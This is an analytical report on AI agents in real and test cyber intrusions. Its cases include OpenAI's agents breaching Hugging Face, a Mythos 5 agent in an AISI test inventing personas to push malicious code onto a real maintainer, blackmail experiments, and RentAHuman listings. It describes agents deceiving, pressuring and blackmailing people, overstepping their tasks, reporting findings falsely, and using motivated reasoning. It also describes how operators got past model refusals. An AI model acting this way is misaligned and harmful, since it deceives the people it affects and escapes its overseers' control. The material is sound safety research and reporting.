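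Anthropic bases its estimate on the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. Speed is good evidence that no person typed each command, but it can't show how much of the plan people had written into the attack software beforehand. Anthropic attributes some of the sequencing to that software, which tracked each attack and managed the transitions between phases.

Anthropic's and MITRE's accounts also differ on who did the planning. Anthropic says Claude divided complex attacks into small tasks for other copies of Claude, but in MITRE's summary, the human operators did this. If MITRE is right, people did more of the work that requires an overall view of the attack. An AI would have to do that work itself to run an attack rather than just speed up human operators. The difference between the accounts may only reflect loose wording in MITRE's short catalogue entry.

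Anthropic sees only how people use Claude, so it would also have missed some of the human work. Claude often overstated its findings, reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results carefully. They may have used other tools for much of this checking, and for much of the work of building the attack software and using what they stole. "80 to 90 percent" is therefore best read as an estimate of Claude's share of the hands-on intrusion work that Anthropic could observe.

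### What people did in the other cases

The novice's logs show the division of labour more directly, because they contain both his instructions and the agents' responses. According to Help Net Security, he often supplied only a vague request, and Claude then researched exposed services, identified possible flaws, wrote the code to exploit them and checked whether it had gained access. In its headline, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) credits the agents with "all the legwork". GTG-1002 had people who could build an elaborate attack system, so its success could have depended on their expertise, but the novice's results are much harder to explain that way.

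In the BOSSAI case, the agents still needed supervision despite being given more freedom. Acronis found many examples of agents failing, inventing results and producing more data than one person could handle. Some of these problems probably arose because the operator had to use weaker models for the attacks themselves. The strongest models of late 2026 might need less checking, but neither this case nor GTG-1002, which relied on a 2025 Claude model, shows how much less.

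OpenAI's agents worked without even this supervision. In about 13 hours, they went from running code on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access on several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production servers in all and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI calls this the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation.

The agents also did work that would normally fall to the leader of a hacking team. One agent took on much of the coordination. While it was active, it sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and the agents that received them often delegated parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Those 700 were a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI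 had launched on the test.

OpenAI's staff had opportunities to intervene earlier. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity inside the research systems. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service, which OpenAI then shut down. OpenAI resumed the tests two days later with some new restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings.

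The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents only on 20 July. Many agents' runs stopped early on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. Hugging Face had meanwhile detected the intrusion itself, largely with the help of AI. The case adds evidence on how agents fare against defenders, which AISI's ranges left out. The agents got far into a live company's systems, but they were detected.

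It is less informative about what an ordinary criminal could do. The agents used OpenAI's computing power, and the model that did most of the work was an internal prototype trained for persistence and cooperation. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its customers would encounter. In later experiments, OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround its public products could make agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. That result concerns how often agents stray from a task. An attacker would be asking them to break in, so the separate filters that block dangerous requests would matter more.

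Symantec captured an AI agent's full instructions with a *honeypot*, a decoy that in this case imitated an unprotected AI service, when the agent tried to use the service as its own model. The instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval and listed about 74 tools. The honeypot did not execute the tools, so there is no record of an attack to examine, and the evidence shows what the agent's makers intended but not whether it worked. The 100,000 figure is an upper limit, which a badly designed agent could reach without breaking into anything.

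### Entry without a deceived employee

In the four cases with actual intrusions, investigators describe attackers getting in through software flaws, exposed services or exposed credentials. These routes are bypasses because none requires the attacker to trick an employee during the attack. The instructions Symantec captured relied on the same kind of entry.

A bypass can still depend on someone's earlier mistake. At Hugging Face, one agent found 14 users' credentials in a public dataset. OpenAI's agents then combined such credentials with flaws in Hugging Face's software. The users had no contact with the agents and so no chance to become suspicious, much like the employees who unknowingly carried infected USB drives across air gaps.

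Five cases can't establish that AI-run intrusions generally avoid employees. Anthropic looks for suspicious use of its models, and Symantec's honeypot attracts only attackers who are looking for AI services, so both could miss a fraudulent call to an accounts clerk. Agents can also use deception without being instructed to. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes one that did so during an AISI test.

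Several of the attackers had to get past a refusal from the AI model rather than from a person. GTG-1002's operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was taking part in defensive testing. They also split the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. The instructions Symantec captured presented credential theft as ordinary software development. A planner who replaces a hired hacker with a commercial model therefore depends on a company that can refuse the work, monitor it and close the account.

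The accounts differ on how serious an obstacle the models' safeguards are. OALABS found that the novice easily got past most of the agents' safeguards. Acronis reports that commercial models helped BOSSAI's operator build the infrastructure but repeatedly refused to look for flaws or exploit them, and Chinese models also refused. Several models asked for proof that the work was legal. The operator never offered a forged letter of authorisation, so nobody knows whether one would have worked.

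BOSSAI's operator turned instead to models that run on a private computer and had been modified not to refuse requests. These were less capable, and the operator's hardware limited them further. Attackers who do this avoid the developer's supervision but get weaker performance. The disadvantage will shrink if freely available models improve and become cheaper to run.

### How far outsiders can check the accounts

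The Hugging Face intrusion is the best documented of the five because Hugging Face and OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, each investigated it and their evidence matched. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials the agents had collected, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own investigation. Both companies had also found the same account at a third company, where the agents had stored material. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to the timeline Schneier quotes.

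The outside review adds useful evidence but has limits, most of which Wijk and colleagues acknowledge. They spent six days at OpenAI, which defined the period they should examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had about 1,300 long transcripts and relied heavily on AI agents to read them, although these agents were often unreliable. METR took no payment, but the team used roughly $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free. Their task did not include confirming the claims in OpenAI's own report.

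The evidence for GTG-1002 is much narrower. Anthropic's report names no victims and lists no technical traces, such as network addresses, that would let other investigators recognise the campaign. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject. The report is embarrassing for a company that promises safe models, but it also publicises their capabilities and recommends AI for defence. The account may still be accurate, but the 80% to 90% estimate is a vendor's claim about its own product.

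In the novice's case, the logs are strong evidence of what he asked for and what the agents did in response. They are weaker evidence that the breaches succeeded, because an agent may record a success that did not happen, as Claude did with credentials in the GTG-1002 campaign. Confirmation from the 14 companies would establish that the breaches happened.

Acronis' claims about BOSSAI need similar care. The operator targeted hundreds of organisations but is known to have breached far fewer. The company reports confirmed breaches at universities and emergency service providers, with medical and personal data stolen. Acronis also calls the activity espionage, while saying that the operator's aims are unclear and that the motive was presumably money. Until the motive is clearer, the case is better evidence of how one person can organise many agents than of how that person hoped to profit.

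### Replacing the operator without replacing the planner

An attack can run without any person carrying out technical steps and still depend on someone who chose the victims, supplied the machines and expects to benefit. GTG-1002 largely fits this description. Its operators handed much of the hands-on work to Claude but still chose the targets and made the important approvals. Anthropic also found signs that they passed their access to other teams after the initial intrusions, so people may have taken over again once Claude had finished.

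Machines and accounts seem the easiest of the planner's contributions to obtain without another person's help. The novice took over other people's servers and ran his copy of Claude on them. The agent that Symantec captured looks for AI services that strangers have left open, so the victim pays for the computing and the attacker has no account that the AI developer could close. OpenAI's agents used an outside company's storage account and another organisation's application without providing a bank card or proof of identity. In each case, theft removes the need for a provider of identity or money services.

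But somebody had to supply the first machine. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers throughout, and the novice needed access to Claude before he could install it elsewhere. An agent that already controls a stolen server might keep running by stealing more, and Symantec's agent includes instructions for reinfecting computers it has lost. Nobody has published a record of that agent in operation, so it is unknown whether it could last long without a person to repair it.

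Collecting the proceeds is harder to judge because the five attacks had different goals. Spies want information, which they can use without a bank account. Cryptocurrency mining turns a victim's computing power directly into money, so nobody has to approve a payment or agree to a ransom. The novice tried to steal $4 million in cryptocurrency, according to BGR. Cryptocurrency can reach an attacker without passing through a bank, but converting it to ordinary money often requires an exchange that checks identities.

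The people still involved in an attack can also expose it. Investigators identified the novice because he had asked the same Claude agent to edit his CV, which contained his full name and location. A more careful planner would have avoided this mistake, but renting servers, paying for AI models or cashing out cryptocurrency may still leave records, however skilled the agent is at hacking.

The Hugging Face attack came closest to having no planner, since nobody chose the victim or stood to profit. It needed no beneficiary only because the agents were looking for information that might help them pass a test, and such information doesn't need to be laundered. If their task had required money, they would also have needed an account or wallet to receive it and a way to spend it.

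## AI agents that deceived or threatened people in tests

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without having to deceive anyone. Two weeks later, agents in a test at AISI tried to deceive real people, although nobody had asked them to. In the phishing and trust experiments, researchers had decided in advance that an AI system would mislead somebody, so the results show how well such systems mislead people, but not whether an agent would try to do so unprompted when its task becomes difficult.

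### The attempt on an open-source project

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute tested seven models in 122 runs while comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. In ten of these runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent.

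That agent searched the public internet for terms related to its task and found an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The project was unrelated to the test, but the agent apparently treated it as relevant. It attempted a *supply-chain attack*, in which an attacker tampers with software that the target is expected to install. The attack needed approval from a *maintainer*, one of the people who decide which changes a project accepts. A maintainer who approved the code without understanding it would have unknowingly helped the attack.

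The agent invented people to put pressure on the maintainer. Willison (2026), a software developer who summarised AISI's longer technical report, says one account proposed the change and another posed as an independent reviewer and endorsed it. The agent also emailed both of the project's maintainers under false names and planted instructions for AI coding assistants that might read the project. When somebody warned publicly that the code was malicious, the first account denied it and the second supported the denial. The agent then edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity.

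The maintainer refused to approve the code. A member of the public suspected it was malicious and opened it in an isolated environment meant for such code, which briefly gave the agent access to that environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. Until then, no system had monitored the agents as they worked.

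Some agents also left help for other agents. One left public messages that offered to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge and gave instructions for reusing its accounts and files. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent deliberately published its login details so that other agents could use them. Later agents found and used what earlier ones had left.

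This reuse makes the 21% figure more uncertain, because an agent that finds a ready-made account and instructions is not making an independent decision. Even if the 43 runs had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 11% to 35%.

### Why the agents turned to people

AISI's basic explanation is that the agents were trying to finish their task, but it says several features of the test also contributed. AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it had switched off the filters developers normally use to block dangerous hacking requests. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the agents had also not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet". AISI had previously thought that models with safety training might not need such instructions.

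Some tasks were also misconfigured. In several runs, the instructions led the agent to conclude wrongly that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond what it was allowed to do. A task that seems impossible gives an agent a reason to look for unusual solutions. But the misconfiguration does not fully explain the incident, because some agents behaved the same way when they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

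Willison finds it "entirely unsurprising" that agents without filters or network restrictions attacked real targets. The set-up explains how they were able to, but not why Mythos 5 attacked them far more often than the other models. GPT-5.6 Sol had similar freedom and did so in one of 35 runs. The remaining five models averaged only about nine runs each, too few to rule out such attacks by any of them.

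### Whether the agent thought the people were real

An agent that deceives someone it knows is real has a more serious fault than one that mistakes the person for a fictional character in an exercise. AISI initially found mixed evidence about whether the agent knew the developers were real. At one point it reasoned, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real", according to iTnews. But it also referred to the developers as "personas" and appears to have treated them as part of the exercise.

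*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this supposed belief affected Mythos 5's actions. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their full history with a summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. They also asked it directly whether the attack was within the rules and whether it would harm anyone.

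After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated, and they call this "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 used these arguments more than any other model tested. Its most common argument was that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers' projects also contain one. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation. All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that let the model continue, whereas ordinary mistakes would probably have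 sometimes supported the opposite one.

This is good evidence that the stated belief did not control the behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what the model "knew", because it relies on the model's written reasoning and answers to questions, which may not reflect what drives its actions. The follow-up runs were also simulated, so any suspicion the model had that it was in a simulation was correct.

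Anthropic reached a similar view after studying incidents in its own tests, including one in which Mythos 5 attacked real systems while describing them as simulated. In July 2026, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to believe this. It withdrew that interpretation in September because it had relied too heavily on the model's statements about itself.

The cause of the biased reasoning is disputed. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion allowed them to finish a task. Anthropic, which can examine the training data, found examples of biased reasoning there but no increase during training. This is evidence against the simplest version of that explanation, though Anthropic did not find a definite alternative. METR, which helped to review the Hugging Face attack, is also due to examine the AISI transcripts independently.

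### How often agents do this in simulations

Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, built 100 invented scenarios resembling the incident. In each, an agent had to solve a hacking challenge, had already failed several times and seemed to have internet access by accident. Another AI model simulated the computers, the websites and the people. The researchers switched off the developers' filters and counted how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project.

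GPT-6 Astra did so in 29% of runs, compared with 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. Järviniemi and colleagues later ran the same scenarios on eight models and got slightly different results for the OpenAI models. They also recorded the main reason each model gave when it did not carry out an attack.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for not doing so |
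|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two models with the same score differ in the last column. Opus 5.5 mostly identified an attack as wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly found no workable way to carry one out. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 that was no more likely to identify attacks as wrong might attack more often.

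The researchers generated scenarios that were likely to provoke this behavior, so these percentages are not estimates of how often agents would behave this way in ordinary use. The rates also change considerably with the scenario. In Anthropic's simulation of a challenge with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. In AISI's scenarios, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 almost never went as far as delivering malicious code.

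GPT-6 Astra's result is particularly hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of runs that the responses it received were fabricated. It may have attacked partly because it thought nobody could be hurt. Souly and colleagues reply that the attacks broke the rules of the exercise either way, and that the model sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real.

Anthropic's newer models had low scores, but they more often suspected that their conduct was being tested and may have behaved well for that reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs.

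Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most and added one sentence saying that anything not listed as permitted was forbidden. The model's most serious attacks then occurred in 4 of 49 runs, down from 26 of 50. This supports AISI's view that the missing instruction contributed to the original incident, although the model still sometimes broke the explicit rule.

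Asking a human for permission would have been another safeguard. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked its operator about a specific action in 82% of runs. The only reply it received was an automatic message telling it to use its judgement, and in 44% of runs it treated this as permission. Letting agents ask questions when nobody is there to answer may therefore make things worse.

### The TaskRabbit worker

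A much earlier and better-known case of deception comes from OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. Evaluators at the Alignment Research Center, whose testing team later became METR, gave the model a task that involved passing a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from software. GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve it. The worker asked, half jokingly, whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a visual impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

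Many retellings understate how much the evaluators did. GPT-4 could not operate a web browser, so a researcher carried out the steps it described. A researcher also suggested using TaskRabbit. The case therefore does not show that GPT-4 thought of hiring a person or could have hired one alone.

But GPT-4 did make up the excuse. When the evaluators asked it to reason aloud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. In that narrow sense the deception was unprompted, and it worked. The request was also easy to grant, because the worker expected to do small jobs for strangers and had little to lose by believing the excuse. The open-source maintainer, by contrast, was responsible for software that other people would run.

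### The blackmail experiments

In June 2025, Anthropic published experiments in which it gave each of 16 leading AI models control of an email account at an invented company. In the best-known scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

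Critics object that the scenario steered the model towards blackmail. The researchers deliberately closed off harmless ways for the model to reach its goal and placed the compromising information among a small number of emails. A model trained on fiction might recognise the plot and continue it. The researchers acknowledged that real situations would offer more options. The 96% figure therefore measures how models respond to a carefully built dilemma and cannot be used to predict how often an AI office assistant would threaten its manager.

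Another result partly supports the idea that models treat tests differently. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs when it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% when it stated that it was in a test. Mythos 5 did the reverse, justifying attacks on its targets by claiming that they were simulated. The difference probably depends on what the model thinks the test is for. A model that suspects its morals are being tested has a reason to behave well, while one that thinks it is in a hacking exercise may regard everyone it meets as a permitted target.

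In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress in reducing misbehaviour in the original blackmail scenarios. They also describe new simulated failures, including agents that coached people to disclose confidential information. They warn that they searched deliberately for such failures and adapted scenarios to particular models, so a low failure rate for another model may mean only that they did not find the version of a scenario most likely to make it fail.

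Outside experiments, at least one agent has tried to pressure a person. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an agent's proposed code, the agent published an article attacking him. Lynch and colleagues describe this as an attempt to coerce him into reversing the decision. A person claiming to run the agent later denied telling it to write such things. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer considers several explanations, including that a human steered the agent. He argues that which explanation is right makes little practical difference, because either way personalised harassment has become easy to carry out and hard to trace.

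None of the simulated blackmail shows whether the threats would have worked, because there was no executive to give in or call the police.

### A slower human campaign

The AISI incident closely resembles an earlier attack on XZ Utils, a data compression tool included in many versions of the Linux operating system. From late 2021, an account named Jia Tan sent useful improvements to the tool's maintainer, Lasse Collin. In 2022, other accounts complained that the project was moving too slowly and pressed Collin to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in early 2024 released versions containing a backdoor that gave hidden access to computers using the tool. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor that March while investigating why some logins took about half a second longer than usual.

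Nobody has publicly established who ran these accounts or how many people were involved. People almost certainly did the work, because the language models of 2021 and 2022 could not have kept up such a campaign.

Both attacks used invented supporters to pressure a volunteer. The main difference was how long the attacker prepared. Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the authority to add malicious code without anyone else's approval, while the Mythos 5 agent was asking strangers to approve its code within about a day and a half. In AISI's later simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes submitted harmless contributions first, which is closer to the XZ approach. Those runs were far too short to show whether an agent could keep up the deception for months.

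These two cases don't show that human attackers are better at this. The XZ Utils attack is famous because it nearly succeeded, and hurried human attempts that fail immediately attract much less attention.

### Tendency and skill

AISI's incident shows that an agent can decide to deceive real people without anyone suggesting it. The TaskRabbit and blackmail cases could not show this, because a researcher suggested hiring the TaskRabbit worker and the person in the blackmail case was fictional. The incident does not show how common the tendency is, because it involved one hard exercise in which the agents were supposed to be attacking something. Anthropic thinks the similar behaviour in its own incidents is unlikely in ordinary use.

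An attack planner would be using agents in the same kind of situation in which they have deceived or threatened people in tests. The planner could set a difficult goal, leave out any rules about people and let the agent decide whom to deceive. The planner might then never have to ask for a phishing message or a false identity, which a model might refuse to provide. In terms of Saito and colleagues' scale, the AI system would choose both the human intermediary and the method.

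The attempt's failure is weaker evidence that AI systems lack the skill to deceive a maintainer. The agent is known to have emailed two maintainers. If it had an independent one-in-ten chance of winning over each, roughly the click rate for AI-personalised emails in Czybik's trial, it would still fail with both 81% of the time. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

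The failure does show poor judgement, however, because the agent chose a project with no connection to its target, so deceiving the maintainers would not have helped it solve the challenge. It also depended on people who could inspect the code. Participants in the persuasion trials had little way to check an AI's claims during the conversation, but a maintainer who opens a proposed change can compare it with the message describing it.

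Mythos 5 did better when no person had to approve its work. In the incident Anthropic investigated, it published a malicious package on PyPI, a public collection of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Mythos 5 used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database. The comparison is rough because the two attacks had different targets, but it suggests that the maintainer's review was a real obstacle.

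Identity checks also stopped agents before they reached anybody they could deceive. In AISI's simulations, GPT-6 Astra's runs often ended when it failed a CAPTCHA or could not get an email address for a new account. Before publishing its package on PyPI, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to register an email address. It tried to use payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to buy the number, but failed and then found a free email service. Järviniemi and colleagues infer from the reasons models gave that some models would attack more often if the practical obstacles were smaller. Easier access to accounts could therefore lead to more attempts to deceive people, even if agents became no better at persuading them.

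## Platforms where AI agents hire people

An AI agent that can't enter a building or pass an identity check may be able to pay someone who can. GPT-4 needed a researcher to operate the TaskRabbit website for it, but RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026, lets software hire people directly. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) reports that the engineer Alexander Liteplo built the platform in a day and a half and launched it with his co-founder, Patricia Tani.

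A developer connects an agent to the site through an ordinary programming interface or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of linking AI models to outside services. The agent can then search people's profiles by location, skill and hourly rate. It can message one person, or post a listing and choose among the applicants. The site holds the payment while the worker does the task. The worker sends back proof, such as a photo that records the time and place, and the agent checks it and releases the money.

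Those steps (finding, instructing, checking and paying) cover most of what a handler does for an accomplice. The agent still needs somebody's money. Clubic's *Les IA peuvent déjà louer des humains* reports that the site adds an 18% fee to the client's bill. The site's terms make the client, meaning the person or company behind the agent, responsible for the agent's actions. A lawyer who examined the payment page for JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) found that it used ordinary cards and bank transfers. An attacker who paid that way would leave a record, unless the card or account belonged to somebody else.

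### What the listings asked for

On 20 February 2026, Mehta and Deshkumar collected all 303 listings publicly visible on the site. Two coders independently judged whether each listing was relevant to security, discussed their disagreements, and sorted the relevant ones into six classes of abuse.

| Class | Listings | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Creating email accounts in bulk |
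| Posing as someone else | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews under another person's profile |
| Reconnaissance and verification | 12 | $10 | Phoning an institution to confirm its opening hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Help with one-time login codes | 1 | $60 | A request for somebody with telecoms skills |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through the poster's link |

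According to the paper's abstract, all six kinds of abuse were available "for a median of $25 per worker". But $25 is the median for all listings, including harmless ones and excluding two joke offers of about a million dollars each. Four of the six kinds of abuse had medians of $13 or less. One listing can offer many places, so the total cost can be much higher than the listed price. For example, 100 new accounts at $12 each cost $1,200.

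Reconnaissance is the largest class, but the label makes some of its listings sound worse than they were. Seven of the 12 came from one system that asked people to telephone a public library. Another asked someone to bring a cold Pepsi to a club in Barcelona and hand it over outside at a set time. Mehta and Deshkumar present it as an agent arranging a physical delivery to a specific person, with no apparent human review. Krook's fuller quotation of the advertisement begins "My human David needs someone to meet him", so the agent was apparently ordering the drink for its own user. The listing shows that software can send a stranger to a specific place at a set time, but it isn't evidence of abuse. A request to find a named person in San Francisco and approach them face to face is more worrying.

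The offers of account fraud and impersonation are better evidence, because they sought help with the same obstacles that stopped some agents in AISI's simulations. One listing, which Mehta and Deshkumar regard as recruitment of money mules, offered $150 for each verified account on a financial platform and drew 35 applications. One of the impersonation jobs drew 72, and the request for help with login codes drew 79. Applying takes little effort, so some applicants might have backed out once they understood the job, but even plainly dubious work attracted candidates.

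Such work also existed long before AI agents did. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research in which about 30% of the jobs on Freelancer.com, a conventional site, involved abuse such as bulk account creation. They put the share on RentAHuman at about 17%. The studies may have defined abuse differently, but the comparison is no evidence that a site built for agents attracts an unusually high share of abusive jobs.

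### Whether an AI did the hiring

Posters submitted 99 of the 303 listings (32.7%) through programmatic channels, 52 through the programming interface and 47 through MCP. This count is fairly reliable because the site gives posters a different identifier for each channel, but it does not establish that an AI chose the tasks.

Mehta and Deshkumar therefore looked for signs of automation. The median gap between consecutive programmatic listings was four minutes, compared with about 34 minutes for website listings. One MCP account posted 20 listings with a median gap of 28 seconds. Many listings reused the same wording, and some included instructions for workers to send results to an address where software would collect them.

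This is good evidence that software submitted the listings, but weaker evidence that software generated the ideas for them, because a person with 20 jobs to advertise could write a short script and produce the same pattern. Some of the return addresses also suggest carelessness, because they always refer to the computer that opens them, so a worker elsewhere could not have used them to deliver anything. Other addresses in the same system were reachable from outside, and workers may have been able to return results through those.

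People were probably behind the clearest abuse, since the two listings that Mehta and Deshkumar excerpt for account creation and impersonation both came through the ordinary website rather than programmatically. The programmatic listings that most suggested an agent acting for itself were odd rather than criminal. One gave the explanation "I need a body" and offered $90 for the design of a robot shell.

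Workers had little chance of knowing whether a person or an AI agent was hiring them. The site labeled 300 of the 303 posters as human, including all 99 that used a programmatic channel.

### How many tasks found a worker

According to one table in the study, posters filled 0.8% of places. That rate would make RentAHuman a poor way to recruit people, but it conflicts with other figures in the paper, which also contains other inconsistent figures.

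| Reported figure | What it conflicts with | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% of places filled | The text counts 295 filled places out of 12,049, which is 2.4% | Without the nine part-filled listings, 101 filled places remain, or 0.8% |
| 97.4% of listings filled or part-filled | 168 of the 303 listings were still open and 50 were cancelled | The calculation divides 295 places by 303 listings |
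| 50,953 applications in the text | A table adds up to 29,953 | The gap is exactly 21,000, which looks like a slip in typing or adding |
| 14 on-site tasks, given as 8.3% | 14 of 303 is 4.6% | 14 is 8.3% of the 168 open listings |
| 51 abusive listings | The six classes add up to 35 | None is apparent |
| Agreement between coders of 0.86 (Cohen's kappa) | 24 disagreements in 303 allow 0.84 at most | None is apparent |

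The first four conflicts don't change the general finding that many people applied and posters accepted few of them. The fifth is more serious, because at least 16 listings count as abuse without belonging to any class. Depending on which number is right, between about 12% and 17% of the listings were abusive. If each coder flagged about a sixth of the listings, 24 disagreements would give a kappa near 0.72. That is still reasonable agreement, but it would mean the labels depended more on each coder's judgement than they would at a kappa of 0.86.

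Even a correct share of filled places would be a misleading guide to an attacker's chances, because a few listings offered hundreds of places each and dominate the total. For an attacker who needs one courier, the more useful measure is how often a listing fills at least one place. The paper records 39 listings as assigned and nine as part-filled, and two of the 37 completed listings show a filled place. By this count, 50 of the 303 listings, or about one in six, filled at least one place.

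The records also miss some work. An agent can book a person directly without posting a public listing, and a worker may do the task before the poster accepts them. To test this, one of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed it, and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. Mehta and Deshkumar suspect that this is widespread, because 35 of the 37 completed listings show no filled places. Some of those posters may have paid outside the site, or given up and closed the listing. The study can't distinguish these cases, so it can't measure how much work people did.

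### A test of simple filters

Mehta and Deshkumar found no sign that the site was moderating its listings, and wrote seven simple rules to test what basic screening would catch. The rules flag listings that, for example, ask people to create accounts, ask for contact outside the platform, or offer many openings at low pay. Together they flagged 52 listings. The coders had judged 51 of these abusive and one harmless.

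The result of one false alarm in 303 listings is less impressive than it sounds. The researchers wrote the rules after reading and labelling these same listings and did not test them on new ones. They counted two borderline listings as abusive only after the rules had flagged them. The false-alarm count also excludes obvious spam and test posts. The researchers expect that a careful poster could evade the rules by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller ones.

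This kind of filter would be least useful against the recruitment that matters most for a physical attack. The rule about many places at a low price produced 35 of the flags, but an attacker who needs a courier wants one person and can offer a normal fee. JURIST describes a related problem in which an agent splits the surveillance of one person into separate errands for different workers. Each listing would look harmless, so a site would have to compare listings to notice the pattern, which is harder if they come from several accounts.

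### The site in practice

Early reports describe many workers and very few employers. Wilkins's *New Site Lets AI Rent Human Bodies* reports that only 83 profiles were visible in launch week, although the site claimed more than 73,000. A $40 job collecting a parcel in San Francisco had 30 applicants but was still not done after two days. Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* cites the site's own figures of more than 160,000 people and 81 agents. Many of the people may have just been curious. Teletica's *Nuevo sitio web permite a la IA alquilar trabajadores humanos* (2026) reports that only a fraction had connected the cryptocurrency wallet they needed at the time to be paid. It also reports that one supposed business client was a company where Liteplo worked.

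Reporters who looked for work had little success. Becher recounts that Reece Rogers of *Wired* cut his rate to $5 an hour and heard nothing. People promoting AI start-ups seemed to be closely managing the agents that did engage with him. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) also reports no earnings, but it may describe the same attempt, because Ars Technica and *Wired* share an owner and often share articles.

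In March, Tani put the number of completed jobs above 5,500, far more than the 295 places filled as of three weeks earlier. Direct bookings and growth could account for part of the difference, but the company has published no breakdown. The site's figure for available work probably counted places rather than listings. On 20 February the home page showed 12,049 "bounties", and the 303 public listings offered exactly 12,049 places. Becher compares 590,000 workers with 11,300 active listings, but the second figure may also be a count of places.

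Growth in the number of people registered on RentAHuman had slowed by late 2026. JURIST reported 776,000 sign-ups in July, and the site's home page, *Hire humans for any task*, showed 787,000 profiles in December. The page did not show how many jobs had been completed, and RentAHuman used it to invite people as well as agents to post tasks.

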